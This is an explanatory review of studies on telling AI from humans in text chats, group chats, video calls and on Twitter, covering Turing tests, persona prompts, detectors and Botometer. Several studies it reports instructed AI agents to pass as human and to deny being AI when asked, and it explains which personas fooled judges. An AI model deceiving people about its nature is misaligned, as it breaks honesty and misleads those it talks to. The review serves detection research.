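Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game" has three players who communicate only by text. In the first version, a man and a woman both claim to be the woman, and an interrogator questions them to find out who is lying. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers now treat as standard, one of the two hidden "witnesses" is a person and the other is a program. Both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to pick the human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure was a forecast, though it is sometimes treated as the test's pass mark.

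In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) explains why this version is easier for the machine to pass. An interrogator with one witness can only compare it with their own idea of how people chat, and may call almost everyone human. An interrogator with two witnesses can compare the program's answers with a real person's, and knows that exactly one of the two is a program. People in ordinary chats are seldom told that a program is taking part.

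Signal detection theory, which d′ comes from, puts a number on the benefit of comparing. For a judge with no bias, whose impressions of humans and of programs follow bell curves of equal width,

share correct with one witness = Φ(d′/2)

share correct with two witnesses = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ does the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. A judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time with one witness and 76% with two. The second figure is also the judge's AUC.

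Early language models did fairly well in two-party tests. In the 2023 online game Human or Not, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model. Players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a model. In a two-party test that Jones and Bergen published in 2024, interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and real people in only 66%. In a later study, GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

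### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen's three-party test first appeared as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. Programs replied after a delay that depended on the length of the messages. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages, enough for about four questions to each witness.

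The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Each language model received a prompt that explained the test, set the goal of seeming human and supplied some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

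The table shows each program's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. The last column comes from a later study with longer games.

| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
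| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators were right only 27% of the time. They were 2.7 times as likely to judge GPT-4.5 human as the real person, so their verdicts were evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Jones and Bergen explain that a program can be judged human more often than real people because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how humans and AI behave, and a program can match those ideas better than a particular person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old too. ELIZA's wins fit this explanation, since some interrogators picked it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which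 they didn't expect from AI.

A model "passes" here if interrogators do not do significantly better than chance, which can happen in a small study even when they have some skill. Undergraduates picked LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games. The true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 55%, so they may have had a modest ability to spot it. GPT-4.5's result is stronger, because interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more than half the time. Interrogators also easily identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were not choosing at random.

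Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with games that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. Another 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Interrogators were right 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa. LLaMa is the only language model tested at both lengths, and its win rate among Prolific workers was nine percentage points lower in the longer games. That gap could easily be chance, and even if the extra time helped interrogators, they still did no better than guessing.

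### What the persona prompt changed

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was still told that it was in a Turing test and should seem human, but interrogators picked it as the human half as often. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how.

The persona fooled the interrogators far more than it fooled a detector. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell which witness was human in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, one of the commercial detectors from the previous section, was right 89% of the time when it read only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which read the transcripts and gave an opinion, were right 78% and 76% of the time. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of the same games.

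| Judge | Correct, AI witness without persona | Correct, AI witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same with and without the persona. The persona's slang and shyness evidently changed what a reader notices but left statistical traces of the model in the text. Those traces are subtler than differences in word frequency, since a simple classifier that used only those frequencies did no better than chance.

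GPTZero did better here than detectors have done on short messages, but it had everything a witness typed and a second witness to compare. When it had to label one conversation at a time, its accuracy fell to 77%. If its errors were split evenly between humans and programs, its flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. On the quiet forum, where 1% of accounts are artificial, a flag would raise the chance that an account is artificial to about 3%.

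GPTZero was right in only 59% of games against ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 spotted ELIZA every time. GPTZero detects the output of language models, and ELIZA isn't one. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' output.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people fail because the evidence is missing or because they don't use it. More than 3,800 people read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by a question with one answer from a person and one from a model. Participants had to say which was which. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5 when they were looking for the AI answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they were looking for the human answer.

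A statistical model that used simple features such as length, typos and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%, so most of the evidence was still present in GPT-5's answers. People relied mainly on length, which helped them identify GPT-4 because its answers were long. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and participants made only modest use of the punctuation and typos that still distinguished them. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, it used those features well and had a d′ of about 2. The experiment used single written answers, so it cannot show how well people would do if they could ask follow-up questions.

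### What interrogators asked and what worked

Jones and Bergen classified the interrogators' strategies in every game, and a game could have several. Interrogators made small talk about daily life, jobs and other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, tested its awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

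Interrogators also gave reasons for their verdicts. The most common was style (27%), which included typos and "humanly" language, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many interrogators cited only a gut feeling.

The strategies and reasons that went with accurate verdicts were less common. Interrogators did best in the few games where they said something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions. They were most often right when the reason they gave was how the witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or that it didn't know something. Asking about the weather or human experiences tended to work worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models easily imitate answers about experiences like being in love because they train on so much writing about them.

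Interrogators chose their own strategies, and those who try odd ones may simply be better at the game, so this result doesn't show that typing nonsense at marlow72 would expose a program. With all but one strategy, undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers who used the same one. Something about the interrogators besides their strategy therefore mattered, which gives some support to the explanation that they differed in skill. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an interrogator who already suspects a witness may try to override its instructions to confirm the suspicion, and would have been right without doing so. Randomly assigning strategies to interrogators would show whether the strategies themselves improve accuracy. Jones and Bergen propose a related study of whether people can learn the techniques associated with success.

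The undergraduates may have had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Still, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over their fellow students 69% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues used interrogators who knew the person they were trying to identify. In 30 rounds among friends, without AI, interrogators tried to tell a friend from someone imitating that friend and were right in 17. In a second study, a program used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ten years of one researcher's messages to imitate the researcher. Friends and colleagues picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, though samples this small could miss a real ability. The rules for the rounds among friends also disqualified players who asked personal questions unrelated to the set topic, which a suspicious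 friend would probably try first.

### Knowing too much

One interrogator decided that a witness was human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Turing expected interrogators to ask about mathematics, chess or poetry, where a machine might reveal itself by failing. Computers now do well at these, while any one person is ignorant of most subjects, so not knowing something has become a sign of being human. A witness who knows too much shows the second kind of inconsistency, abilities that don't fit the person the witness claims to be.

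The moderator's question about wiring rules in the 1980s was therefore a poor one. A retired electrician and a language model could both answer it well, so the likelihood ratio of a good answer is close to 1. A question that few retired electricians could answer would be more useful. Suppose 5% of them could answer it, compared with 90% of accounts run by a language model that hasn't been told to hide what it knows. A correct answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 18, and an admission of ignorance would have a ratio of about 0.1, which is good evidence of a human.

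Operators can weaken this cue with a sentence in the prompt. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, note that the prompt in one of the two-party tests made the model play someone who was bad at math and happy to admit not knowing things. If such a prompt cut the share of artificial accounts that answer the moderator's question from 90% to 20%, a correct answer would still have a ratio of 4 and remain evidence that the account is artificial, but ignorance would have a ratio of 0.84 and be almost no evidence that the account is human.

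### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English. Models have much less Finnish text to train on, and colloquial Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance.

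In May 2026, 36 people completed the test, each acting as a judge and as someone else's human witness at the same time. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, and picked the one they thought was human. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. Each question, with its answers and verdict, counted as one sequence, and the judge gave a final verdict after at least three. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

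Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for the persona. The resulting prompt describes a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses everyday expressions, forgets details and is sometimes inconsistent. Bergen had doubted that models could work out what it takes to appear human, but ChatGPT 5.2 did so when asked to write the instructions as a separate step. Segersven and Henttonen added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a cue that had helped people spot GPT-4 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

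To score the judges, Segersven and Henttonen counted any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided, then calculated

score = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A score of 1 means every verdict was right, 0 means right and wrong verdicts were equally common, and −1 means every verdict was wrong. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, for a score of 1/36, or 0.03. Across all 178 sequences, the score was −0.02.

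The model therefore passed, but with only 36 final verdicts, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right more than twice as often as they were wrong.

Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the sequences by what the judge had relied on:

| Basis of the verdict | Sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic: slang, grammar, typos | 58 | −0.35 |
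| Selfhood: memories, emotions, tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical: known or presumed traits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Situated: senses and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Sequential: consistency and other information from earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half the judges started with language, and it misled them. A score of −0.35 over 58 sequences means about 20 more wrong verdicts than right ones. The most common mistake was to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign that the other party was human. Sixteen judges did this in 23 sequences, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

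In one such exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their 10-year-old selves. One said to worry less about what others think, and the other said to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first as human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, which Segersven and Henttonen present as an example of informal language misleading a judge. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote casual Finnish because it was prompted to, while the human witnesses had no such instructions and often wrote more formally.

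In imitation games between people, language has been the most reliable cue, because outsiders struggle to imitate a group's way of talking. Language models can imitate it without difficulty, and judges who assumed they couldn't did worse than chance. Treating a good command of the group's way of talking as a sign of a machine would also be unreliable, because an operator can just as easily ask the model for formal Finnish.

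Selfhood and technical cues did better. Selfhood scored 0.14, just significantly better than the rest. Technical cues scored higher, but that score was based on only 24 sequences and narrowly missed significance. The two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the sequences, so the smaller differences between strategies are tentative. Judges who used selfhood at least once were less confident in their final verdicts, even though it was one of the better guides.

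Jones and Bergen classified what interrogators asked, while Segersven and Henttonen classified what judges based their verdicts on. The selfhood result may therefore not conflict with the English test, where asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. A judge who asked about childhood but decided by a missing comma would count under experiences in the first scheme and under language in the second. Personal questions may be more useful than they appeared in the English test, if the judge pays attention to the content of the answers.

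Very few judges looked for contradictions. Sequential judgments make up only 9 of the 178 sequences, and their score of −0.11 means that judges gave one more wrong verdict than right. With so few cases, the true score could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so we can't tell from this test whether consistency is a useful cue. The prompt also let the model forget details and change its views, so an occasional contradiction would be poor evidence of a human. We also can't infer much from a handful of answers in one sitting about claims made months apart, like marlow72's about having daughters.

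### The opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues set out to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible in a three-party test, and interrogators identified the program, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. Students and staff at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand played in person, in separate rooms, with no time limit, and the games lasted 14 minutes on average. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. The program fell far short of Turing's standard, which required it to fool people about as often as the men did.

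They suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found that models pass. Their own data give this little support, since game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games were about as long as theirs, and the Finnish games were longer, but interrogators did no better than chance in either test.

The model and its prompt are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo had to play a student at the university and answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. Formal prose full of errors is an odd way for a student to chat, and the interrogators came from the same university. Jones and Bergen found a milder version of the same result in five-minute tests, where interrogators identified GPT-4o 79% of the time when it had no persona. In another small three-party test, which Temtsin and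 colleagues describe, interrogators spotted ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 seven-minute games.

Temtsin and colleagues think their result may apply to other language models. The later results for GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 make that unlikely, and both of those models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. But the studies differ in model, prompt and setting, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed to the different results. Repeating the Canterbury games with an old and a new model, each tested with both the formal prompt and a casual persona, would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

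## Undisclosed AI teammates in group chats

Yan and colleagues added AI agents to group chats without telling the participants. The forum members who reported marlow72 as a bot were in a similar position, since they had come to talk about heat pumps and nobody had told them a program might be taking part. Interrogators in a Turing test, by contrast, know that a program is present. Participants in the group chats labeled their AI teammates as AI only slightly more often than they labeled their human teammates as AI. A simple statistical model, given the same conversations, identified the AI almost every time.

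### The experiment

The analysis covers 786 adults, recruited online in August and September 2025, in 471 groups of three. A group had three people, two people and one agent, or one person and two agents. All members, human or AI, appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Each group spent ten minutes discussing one of three tasks by text. Some ranked twelve items from a plane wreck by their usefulness for surviving a northern winter, some debated whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians, and the rest invented a film plot about artificial general intelligence.

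Supportive agents praised ideas and invited others to speak, while contrarian agents questioned suggestions and disrupted agreement. Both were prompted to write messages of at most 20 words, use casual language at least 90% of the time, make spelling or grammar mistakes in about 30% of messages, and avoid em dashes. If someone asked an agent whether it was an AI, it had to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". Yan and colleagues do not identify the language model, but *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) identifies GPT-5 as the model behind agents with the same names and posting schedule.

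The researchers also programmed each agent to check the chat about every 25 seconds, with a random variation of up to a quarter either way, and to post half the time, or about once every 50 seconds. No agent could post more than three messages in a row. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that a panel of five researchers had compared several schedules, including strict turns and fixed intervals. In a separate pilot, 15 people rated the agents an average of 5.4 out of 7 for seeming human.

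After the discussion, participants rated both teammates and marked each one as human, AI or "not sure". They did not learn that they would be asked this until the discussion was over and they could no longer test their teammates.

### What an accusation was worth

| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates (685 judgments) | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) |
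| Human teammates (887 judgments) | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) |

The d′ was 0.117, with a plausible range of −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have had no ability to detect AI teammates. An accusation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 (31.7% / 27.6%), and leaving out the "not sure" answers barely changes this ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 1.15 should barely change anyone's opinion. On the quiet forum, where 1% of accounts are artificial, one member's report that marlow72 is a bot would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.1%. On the forum where 30% are artificial, the same report would raise it to 33%. The moderator of the quiet forum would need about 34 independent reports to reach even odds, but members' reports would not be independent, because the members have all read the same posts and probably share the same ideas about how bots write. A verdict of "human"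 is just as weak, with a ratio of 0.94.

Even 1.15 may be too high, because it combines different kinds of groups. In groups of two people and one agent, each person judged one human and one AI teammate. When the agent was contrarian, participants called it AI 28.0% of the time and their human teammate AI 27.4% of the time. When it was supportive, the figures were 27.0% and 29.3%, so participants called the human AI slightly more often than the agent. The small overall advantage therefore came from people whose teammates were both AI.

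Yan and colleagues also looked for individuals who were good at detecting AI teammates and concluded that detection was uniformly poor. But each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell skill from luck. Among the 349 participants who had taken an AI literacy test, scores did not predict who did better.

### What the conversations contained

To check whether the participants failed because ten minutes of chat held no usable evidence, Yan and colleagues took ten numbers from their profile of each teammate. Eight described the teammate's language, and the other two were the average time the teammate took to post after the previous message and how much that time varied. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a probability, to learn which combinations pointed to an AI.

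They tested the model on 149 groups of two people and one agent, scoring only groups it had not been trained on. Its AUC was 0.983, which would correspond to a d′ of about 3 if the scores for people and agents followed bell curves of equal width. The participants' own verdicts had an AUC of about 0.52, with "not sure" counted as halfway between the other two answers. The highest-scoring member was the AI in 95.3% of groups, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Picking the AI this way was easier than the participants' task in one respect, because it assumed exactly one AI per group, which the participants did not know.

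The table compares the features that identified agents in these mixed groups with those that were associated with accusations across the whole experiment. Each number shows how the odds change when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Odds that the teammate was AI | Odds that a participant said "AI" rather than "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational style | × 10.8 | × 0.79 |
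| Positive tone | × 3.1 | no clear effect |
| Variety of vocabulary | × 1.5 | no clear effect |
| Function-word rate | × 0.25 | no clear effect |
| Average response time | no clear effect | × 0.81 |

Conversational style, such as internet slang, "yeah" and "um", was the strongest sign of an agent, but participants took it as a sign of a person. It may have been a sign of an agent because the prompts disguising the agents as people required casual language almost all the time, while people discussing a plane crash are not always so chatty. Judges in the Finnish Turing test made a similar mistake when they trusted colloquial Finnish.

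A moderator could not use the table as a checklist. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that only supportive agents sounded more positive than people and that contrarian agents sounded less positive, although the table seems to imply that a cheerful teammate is more likely to be a machine. The figure for tone holds only in combination with the other features, and few people could calculate their combined effect in their heads during a chat.

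### Words, timing and goals

Removing the two timing features changed almost nothing. The AUC stayed at 0.983, and the model picked the AI in 96.6% of groups, slightly more than before. In this experiment, the agents' word statistics were therefore better evidence than their timing, and word statistics are closer to surface artifacts than to timing or goals.

The experiment's design partly explains that result. The researchers had chosen a schedule that would look natural, so the experiment shows that an operator can disguise an agent's timing, but it provides little evidence about operators who don't try to. The two timing features were also crude, and ten minutes is too short to reveal whether an account is active around the clock. The agents' goals could not have helped identify them either, because they had the same task as everyone else and nothing to sell, unlike an account that keeps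 recommending one brand of heat pump. The researchers did not measure whether agents contradicted themselves.

The model also learned from labeled examples of the same agents, running on the same prompts and doing the same three tasks, which no moderator would have. Yan and colleagues did not test it on agents with a different prompt or language model, and detectors for longer texts have failed badly on some new models. The AUC of 0.983 shows that the conversations contained enough information to identify these agents, but not that an observer meeting them for the first time could have known which features to look at. Participants had no examples or warning, and they had a task to finish. Showing people a few labeled conversations beforehand would reveal how much of the gap between them and the model comes from missing training and how much from the difficulty of tracking word frequencies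 by eye.

### Why people missed the evidence

Participants wrote a short explanation of each verdict, about twelve words on average. Most made general remarks about how human the answers seemed. Yan and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common with each kind of verdict. "Fast" was the most distinctive word both when participants correctly accused an agent and when they wrongly accused a person. "Repeating" and "script" were also unusually common in accusations against people, as were "slang" and "emotions" when participants mistook an agent for a person.

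Response time did not help to identify agents in the mixed groups, and across all groups the agents were, if anything, slower than people with otherwise similar profiles. Suspicion of quick replies therefore had no basis here, though it may once have been sensible. Whether a message was fluent or seemed scripted was no better as a clue, because many people write fluently or repeat themselves when they have ten minutes to agree on a ranking.

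These habits account for only a small part of what participants decided. When the researchers used the same ten features to predict participants' verdicts instead of the truth, the AUC was 0.527. People judged more by a general impression that the features did not capture than by consistently following the wrong features. Their verdicts were associated with their ratings of how human and trustworthy a teammate seemed, but this explains little, since rating a teammate's humanness is almost the same as deciding whether the teammate is human.

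Participants noticed the agents' attitudes. They rated supportive agents 5.8 out of 7 for supportiveness and contrarian ones 4.5, and they trusted the supportive agents more. This helped them decide whom they liked working with, but both kinds of agent passed as human about equally often. People can be encouraging or difficult too, so an agent's attitude did not help participants tell whether it was artificial.

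The agents also affected the groups that failed to spot them. According to *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, people who shared a group with another person and a contrarian agent felt less safe speaking up than people in all-human groups, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Independent raters also scored their discussions lower. A supportive agent improved the discussion. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well participants had identified the agents. No human actors played the same roles, so a contrarian person might have been just as harmful.

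### Players who know an AI is present

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) also put an AI agent with carefully timed messages into group chats, but they told everyone that one player was an AI. The groups played Mafia, in which players try to work out who is secretly on the opposing side. The agent ran on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. It decided when to speak based on how much the others were saying, and waited about a second per word to imitate typing.

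The agent's timing closely matched the humans', but its messages averaged 10.7 words and theirs 4.2. Asked afterward which player was the AI, 59.6% of players answered correctly. With about eight players per game, guessing would have been right only about 15% of the time. Eckhaus and colleagues nonetheless present the result as evidence that people struggled, since more than 40% were wrong. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the human players, an accusation would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 9. Knowing that there was an AI to find probably helped players identify it. The agent's long messages and weaker model may have helped too, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

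Middle schoolers at a US summer camp had an even stronger reason to look for AI. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), three students sat in one room and chatted anonymously with each other and with three AI doubles, each imitating one of them. After 100 seconds everyone voted on whom to remove, and the game ran for three rounds. The doubles used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For each new message, the model decided whether to reply, drafted a reply and rewrote it in the style of the student it was copying.

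Students voted for an AI 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second. These figures overstate how well students could detect AIs. A student in a full game had three AIs and two other people to choose from, so a random vote would hit an AI 60% of the time, and every student could easily recognize the double using their own name. If all six players had stayed in throughout, an accusation would have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 on the first day and 4.3 on the second.

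The improvement came even though the doubles were better on the second day, when the students gave the AI more personal details and samples of their slang to copy. In a simple comparison, the difference between days could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but a more detailed analysis of 215 votes, which accounted for the round and the number of players left, found a significant improvement.

On the first day, some students relied on grammar. "The grammar is too perfect," one said, adding that kids don't write that way in chats. This led students to vote out classmates who spelled and punctuated well. Others noticed that the doubles repeated themselves, recited the hobbies on their forms and were always first to answer the opening question.

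Later, students more often exploited what an AI in the chat could not know, and messages that did so rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total. One student typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" and also asked how many people were in the chat. The AI said six, but the students knew that only three of the players were human. Students also looked for things the doubles avoided doing. One insisted that "The AI can't accuse people", but the prompt allowed accusations, so the student had mistaken a habit of these doubles for a limit.

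Schumacher and colleagues credit the change in strategy for the better results, but did not test the strategies separately. The text alone contained plenty of evidence. The doubles' messages were almost four times as long as the students'. Two researchers who had not been in the room later identified the AIs from the transcripts with about 92% accuracy on both days, though they had no time limit and had seen the game before. Three language models that read the transcripts, including GPT-4o-mini itself, did little or no better than a rule that called everyone human. As in the adults' group chats, judges who didn't know what to look for could miss the evidence in the text.

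The students' best questions also depended on being in the same room. A moderator in another city cannot ask marlow72 about the wallpaper and check the answer. Repeated games with feedback may be easier to reproduce. The students learned after each game who had been human, while a forum member who reports a bot seldom finds out whether the report was right.

### Video calls

People have many more cues to judge by when an agent has a face and a voice. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people each had a video call with an AI agent that had a synthetic face and voice and instructions to pass as human. The calls lasted at least ten minutes and covered small talk, a mock job interview, party planning or a shared story. As in the group chats, the participants did not know they would be talking to an AI.

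Afterward, 80.5% said they had realized within ten seconds, and 1% said they never had. The most common giveaways were unnatural movement (18.0% of the cues they described), the voice (16.1%) and facial expressions (11.3%). Response delays made up 6.6%, even though the agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to start answering, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face. One participant noticed the agent "mirroring a lot of my phrasing", but few people mentioned the wording. Participants were more likely to call the conversation "very realistic" than the picture or the sound.

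Barrington and colleagues told participants that they had been talking to an AI, then asked how long they had taken to realize it, so the 80.5% is not a detection rate. People may exaggerate how quickly they realized something once they know the answer. Nobody in the study had a call with a real person, so neither a false positive rate nor a likelihood ratio can be calculated. A real person with a bad connection can also freeze, lag and move their lips out of sync with the sound.

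Software was best at detecting the agents from their words, the part of the call that people found most convincing. Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors on the transcripts, audio and video. The best text detector had an AUC of 0.93 on agents from one of the two companies that supplied the faces and 0.81 on agents from the other. The best audio detector had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.73. The video detectors did worse than the best audio detector on the first company's agents, but the best video detector about matched it on the second company's. Text detectors varied greatly, and Binoculars, which works well on some longer documents, did no better than guessing. The audio and video detectors had learned mostly from recordings altered or generated in advance, and live agents evidently leave different traces.

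## Social bots on Twitter

Participants in a group chat know a teammate for only ten minutes, but a Twitter account can have years of posts, thousands of followers and a public record of whom it replies to and when. Researchers have searched such records for social bots since about 2010. They built classifiers that scored almost perfectly on the bots in their own collections but often failed on others. In 2023, the best-known classifier missed nearly all the accounts in a network that ran on ChatGPT. Researchers found the network only because its operator had let the accounts post ChatGPT's refusals.

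### How Botometer scores an account

The best-known classifier is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 as BotOrNot. Its early versions described each account with more than 1,000 numbers, according to *Social Bots* (2023) by Yang, Varol and colleagues. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes the developers' description of these numbers. Some come from the profile, such as the age of the account, the length of its screen name and whether it still has the default picture. Others measure the content of the tweets, such as how many nouns, verbs and adjectives they contain and how positive they sound. The rest describe when the account posts, who its friends are and what its network looks like.

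A random forest turns these numbers into a score. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the account and then classifies it as a bot or a human. Because the result of one test determines the next, a tree can combine different kinds of evidence. For example, it might classify an account that posts two hundred times a day as human if the account has a million followers, as a busy journalist's might, but as a bot if it has twelve. The score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. Users often misread a score of 60% as meaning that 60% of accounts with that score were bots, so the developers switched to a scale from 0 to 5.

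Botometer's random forest learns from labeled accounts, and some of the labels are doubtful. In 2019 the public collection behind Botometer held 57,155 "bots" and 30,853 "humans". Gallwitz and Kreil point out that some of the "bots" were labeled that way because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", which human activists use to gain followers quickly.

Botometer can no longer score new accounts. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data in 2023. According to OSoMe's project notes, *Botometer X Python API*, the tool has offered only archived scores since June 2024, based on data from before June 2023.

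### False alarms

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer's third version mostly on easy cases. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots were self-declared. They resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots and applied a threshold of 0.76 out of 1, taken from another team's published research. Of the accounts that Botometer flagged, 41% belonged to people, and it missed about 80% of the bots. A bot was therefore about 8 times as likely to be flagged as a human account, which is the flag's likelihood ratio. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to people and the ratio was only 1.8.

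They then manually checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged as bots. One had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically, so a classifier could reasonably classify her account as automated. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over three months, the scores of 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once. Two teams could therefore study the same accounts a week apart and count different numbers of bots. The developers released a better fourth version in 2020, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected the problems with other languages and with changes over time to persist.

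### Spambots that passed as people

During the 2014 election for mayor of Rome, one candidate hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and some humans tried to start conversations with them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted the message within minutes.

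In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) describe this group and two others, one promoting a phone app and the other advertising products on Amazon. They call these accounts social spambots, to distinguish them from older spambots that repeatedly send the same scam links or job offers. Twitter had suspended 99% of the accounts in a group that spammed scam links, but less than 5% of those in each group of social spambots.

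The researchers also paid 247 Twitter users to classify about 4,300 accounts. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided. They identified 91% of the traditional spambots but only 24% of the social ones, and they mistook 8% of the genuine accounts for spambots.

The next table compares these annotators with BotOrNot and with a method that looks for accounts acting alike. The likelihood ratios are for the Rome accounts and are calculated from the published rates.

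| Judge | Rome accounts caught | Genuine accounts flagged | Likelihood ratio | Amazon advertisers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | 8% | 8% | 1.0 | 51% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 8% | 2.5 | 95% |
| Comparison of accounts | 97% | 2% | 51 | 86% |

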